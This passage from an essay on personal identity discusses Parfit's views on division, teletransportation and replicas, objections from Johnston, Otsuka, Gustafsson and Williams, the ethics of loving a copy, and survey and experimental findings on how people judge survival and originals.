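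Parfit also puts the point as a formula, PI = R + U. Personal identity (PI) is relation R plus uniqueness (U), which means that nobody else has relation R to you. Suppose half of Parfit's brain is already in his brother Jack's body when a surgeon drops the other half and destroys it. Uniqueness then holds, so on this view the man who wakes up in Jack's body is Parfit. If the other half had been successfully transplanted too, neither man would have been Parfit. But the accident doesn't change how the man in Jack's body is related to Parfit, so Parfit concludes that uniqueness can add only a little value.

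Division would have some drawbacks. Both men would want to write the same book, and the woman Parfit loves couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and each would be proud of the other. Division would be less useful for getting out of an unpleasant duty, because neither man would want to be the one to do it.

### Does it follow that identity doesn't matter?

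Parfit's other argument, which doesn't involve anyone dividing, is that if personal identity just consists in certain other facts, only those facts can matter. Suppose he is partly paralysed, and surgeons can graft his head onto the healthy body of a twin brother whose brain is dying. People who think a person is a body will say the operation kills him. But on their view, his death would consist only in getting a new body below the neck, which he would welcome if he believed he would survive. So he thinks he should accept the operation, whether the right name for the person who wakes up is his or his brother's.

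The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that this is backwards. A beating heart may not matter in itself but may matter because it helps keep someone alive. Johnston adds that if everything consists of facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he has a closer relation in mind. Anyone who understood the word "person" and knew all the facts about someone's physical and psychological continuity could work out whether that person had survived, but nobody could work this out just from knowing English and how the particles moved.

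That is a good answer to the point about particles, but it assumes there is no further fact about who will wake up. Parfit says that if an unfamiliar creature wriggles after an injury, whether it is in pain can't be merely a question of words. Many people would say the same about whether *they* will feel the pain if the man on Mars stubs his toe. Parfit can reply that somebody will certainly feel it, and that the only open question is whether to call him the traveller. People who find this reply unconvincing probably won't be persuaded by the case of the grafted head either.

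Johnston also denies that cases of division tell us anything about what to value in the actual world, where people don't divide. *Johnston on fission* (2004) argues that even if this is true, it isn't true for the reasons he gives. Johnston's claim has some merit, though. A club that requires members to vote in person might waive the rule during a flood, and nobody would conclude that attendance had never mattered. Similarly, someone could care about identity in ordinary life and make an exception for division. Parfit would presumably ask why division should be an exception if identity is what matters.

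A bigger problem for the traveller is that Parfit's two survivors each have half of the original brain, while the man on Mars has none of it. So someone can accept everything Parfit says about division and still refuse the scanner. Otsuka (2016) takes this position. He agrees that you can rationally look forward to somebody else's experiences, including those of the people you divide into, but denies that you can do so for a replica, because you turn into somebody else when you divide, whereas a replica merely replaces you. To reject this, Parfit has to rely on his claim that any cause of psychological continuity is good enough, a claim that the case of division doesn't support.

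### Pills and backups

Gustafsson argues in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that psychological continuity isn't enough without a continuing brain. He starts from one of Parfit's examples, a real kind of sleeping pill that causes amnesia. Someone who takes it stays awake for an hour, but in the morning can't remember the second half of that hour.

Suppose you took the pill nearly an hour ago. The person who wakes up in your bed will remember your afternoon but nothing you are thinking now. If what matters is a chain of memories running forward in time, nothing connects you to that person. Learning that you have taken this pill should then be as bad as learning that you have taken a deadly poison, which is absurd.

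We could also let the chain run backwards. You remember this afternoon, and so will the person who wakes up tomorrow, so the afternoon connects the two of you. But when Parfit divides, both survivors remember his life before the operation, so each would have the same kind of reason to worry about the other's old age as about his own. Gustafsson finds this implausible too, and concludes that the psychological links must come about through the continued existence of a brain.

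One could object that memories aren't the only links, since your beliefs and desires will still be there in the morning. Gustafsson worries that causal links of this sort can also hold in trivial ways that don't seem to matter, unless we restrict how they come about. A patternist can still say that the person who wakes up has all but half an hour of this evening's pattern. That seems to explain naturally why nobody minds taking the pill.

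It is also an argument for Moravec's backups. Suppose a woman records her mind on tape and dies half an hour later. The person who wakes up from the tape will be missing that half hour, which the pill would also have erased. A patternist will ask why losing it should be a catastrophe with the tape if it is trivial with the pill. The natural answer is that the same brain wakes up after the pill, and Gustafsson says that having the same brain is what matters.

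Parfit accepts something like the patternist's comparison. In one version of his story, the scanner leaves the man on Earth alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. According to Gustafsson, Parfit thinks the dying man's relation to his replica's long life contains what matters, but that it wouldn't if both men were going to live long. This implies that falling ill can give a man a reason to look forward to someone else's life, which is odd. Gustafsson calls this view somewhat arbitrary, and says Parfit agrees that it is hard to believe.

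### Would you love the copy?

The traveller's wife has to decide how to feel about the man who comes home from Mars, though her own survival isn't in question.

Williams worries that in a world with many copies of Mary Smith, we might come to love a type rather than any one person. He takes this as a reason not to undervalue "the deeply body-based situation we actually have". He admits it is grotesquely misleading to say that loving a person is basically loving a body, but he thinks the alternatives don't sound very spiritual either.

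Parfit replies by distinguishing two imaginary societies. In one, which he takes from Thomas Nagel, people over 30 enter a machine once a year that destroys their body and builds a youthful replica, and nobody ever has two replicas at once. He imagines that you move there and fall in love with Mary Smith, who then uses the machine. Parfit thinks that you ought to love her replica and that any reason not to would be a bad one. He argues that she hasn't lost some deep further fact of identity, because there is no such fact, and that she hasn't suffered something nearly as bad as death.

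Parfit doubts that anyone's love is for a particular body. Even a purely physical obsession is with a kind of body, so it could transfer to an identical twin. Ordinary love for Mary couldn't transfer to her twin, who wasn't there for the months or years you spent with Mary, whereas Mary's replica remembers all of them.

The other society has many copies of the same person, such as fifty replicas of Greta Garbo as she was at 30. Parfit agrees with Williams that these would be tokens of a type, and that loving the type would be very different from ordinary love. But if you and one of the fifty loved each other, your love would shift from the type to her as your history together grew.

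*What Matters in Love* (2018) argues that Parfit misses how far Williams's claim is about love rather than identity. Nagel's society gives this some support, since the machine there could produce a second Mary Smith at any time and only the inhabitants' decision prevents it. A husband might be disturbed just by knowing that he could order another wife.

If we love someone for her qualities, such as her kindness and sense of humour, then a perfect copy would be as good as the original, and a kinder and funnier woman would be even better. But few people think they should replace their wives for that reason. Grau holds that loving someone includes appreciating that she is irreplaceable. In *The Individual as an Object of Love*, Saunders and Stern try to accommodate both this attachment to an individual and the idea that we love people for their qualities.

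If love attaches to a particular person, an exact copy may be no substitute. A widow who has lost her wedding ring might be glad to have a perfect replica, but it wouldn't be the ring her husband put on her finger.

Parfit's appeal to shared history seems to avoid both problems, since it excludes the funnier woman and the twin but includes the replica. It isn't clear, though, that the replica has that history. Parfit calls her memories quasi-memories, which are like memories except that the experiences may have been someone else's. You may be satisfied that she knows about your first holiday together from the inside. But if you want the woman who was there, you still have to know whether the replica is that woman. So we can't use shared history to decide whether love should transfer to a copy until we know whether the history is the copy's own.

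If Otsuka is right, a replica could also be everything the traveller's wife wanted in a husband, even though the man who pressed the button had nothing to look forward to.

### What do people believe?

In 2020, researchers repeated the 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each answer.

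| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teletransporter that uses new matter | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 28% | 54% | 18% |

In 2009, more philosophers chose survival than death for the teletransporter. But the researchers included many more departments in 2020 and treated skipped questions differently, so the figures don't show that philosophers have changed their minds. The lower support for surviving as an emulation suggests that some philosophers doubt that a computer could carry a mind, or at least the same person. About 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, more than thought the traveller would survive. Presumably some who favour that view think the psychology has to continue in the same brain.

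None of this directly shows whether philosophers think a copy is as good as the original. Parfit says that when he divides he is about to die, but that this way of dying is about as good as ordinary survival. A philosopher who agreed with him might tick "death" for the teletransporter and still be willing to use it.

People who aren't philosophers may seem to support either a psychological view of survival or a bodily one, depending on how someone asks them. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno tested this with Williams's puzzle about whether a man who is going to lose all his memories should fear pain that will come afterwards. When asked in general terms what survival requires, people tended to mention psychological features such as memory, but when told about a particular patient, they tended to say that he would still feel the pain.

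Sara Weaver and John Turri tested the assumption that a person can't be in two places at once. Their participants consistently judged that one person existed in two places at the same time. If people believe this, they may accept more readily than philosophers do that two copies could both be the traveller. But people also say that the same film is showing in two cinemas, so it is hard to know whether the participants meant numerical identity. Even if they did, their judgments wouldn't resolve the contradiction that branching creates.

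People often prefer an original object to a copy. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could duplicate things. Children were less willing to accept a duplicate of an object they were attached to, such as a blanket they slept with, than a duplicate of a favourite toy. In another experiment, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact copy of it, but showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object. So the preference appears early and isn't a general dislike of copies.

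George Newman and Paul Bloom studied why adults value an original painting more than a perfect duplicate, and found evidence for two reasons: the original is the product of a unique creative act, and the artist physically touched it. Goodman's theory of forgery likewise makes a painting's history essential to it. But neither of Newman and Bloom's reasons applies easily to a person, since nobody values the traveller because of who touched him. Replacing the traveller with a copy may also end his life, which is not a risk when a child swaps a blanket for a copy.

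These findings are useful for checking claims about what everybody believes, but like people's reactions to the green button, they are much weaker evidence about whether those beliefs are true. If value depends on what people care about, a preference for originals might be all that makes a blanket irreplaceable. But a preference couldn't in the same way make it true that the traveller will have no more experiences.

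### Is the fear of losing the original a leftover?

Moravec expects that someone with a secure and recent backup might still panic when facing death. He calls this reaction an "evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past" and compares it to being afraid of flying even though accidents are rare.

The comparison with fear of flying assumes that travellers survive the scanner, which is what Moravec needs to show. We know that fear of flying is exaggerated because we can count the planes that land safely. We couldn't do the same for travellers who survived the scanner, because every copy would say that he had arrived, whether or not the original had died.

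The fear is no more convincing as evidence that we are living bodies and not patterns, as a critic of patternism might argue. Until now, a person's body and pattern have always been destroyed together, so a fear of death would have helped our ancestors whether they were bodies or patterns. It would be surprising if evolution had given us a reliable sense of the difference.

Parfit thinks people can accept a view on reflection and still feel as if it were false, as they do with fears they know to be groundless. That may describe a convinced patternist who is afraid to press the green button. But even on Moravec's view, someone who relies on an old backup has reason to be afraid, because they would lose everything that has happened to them since the recording.
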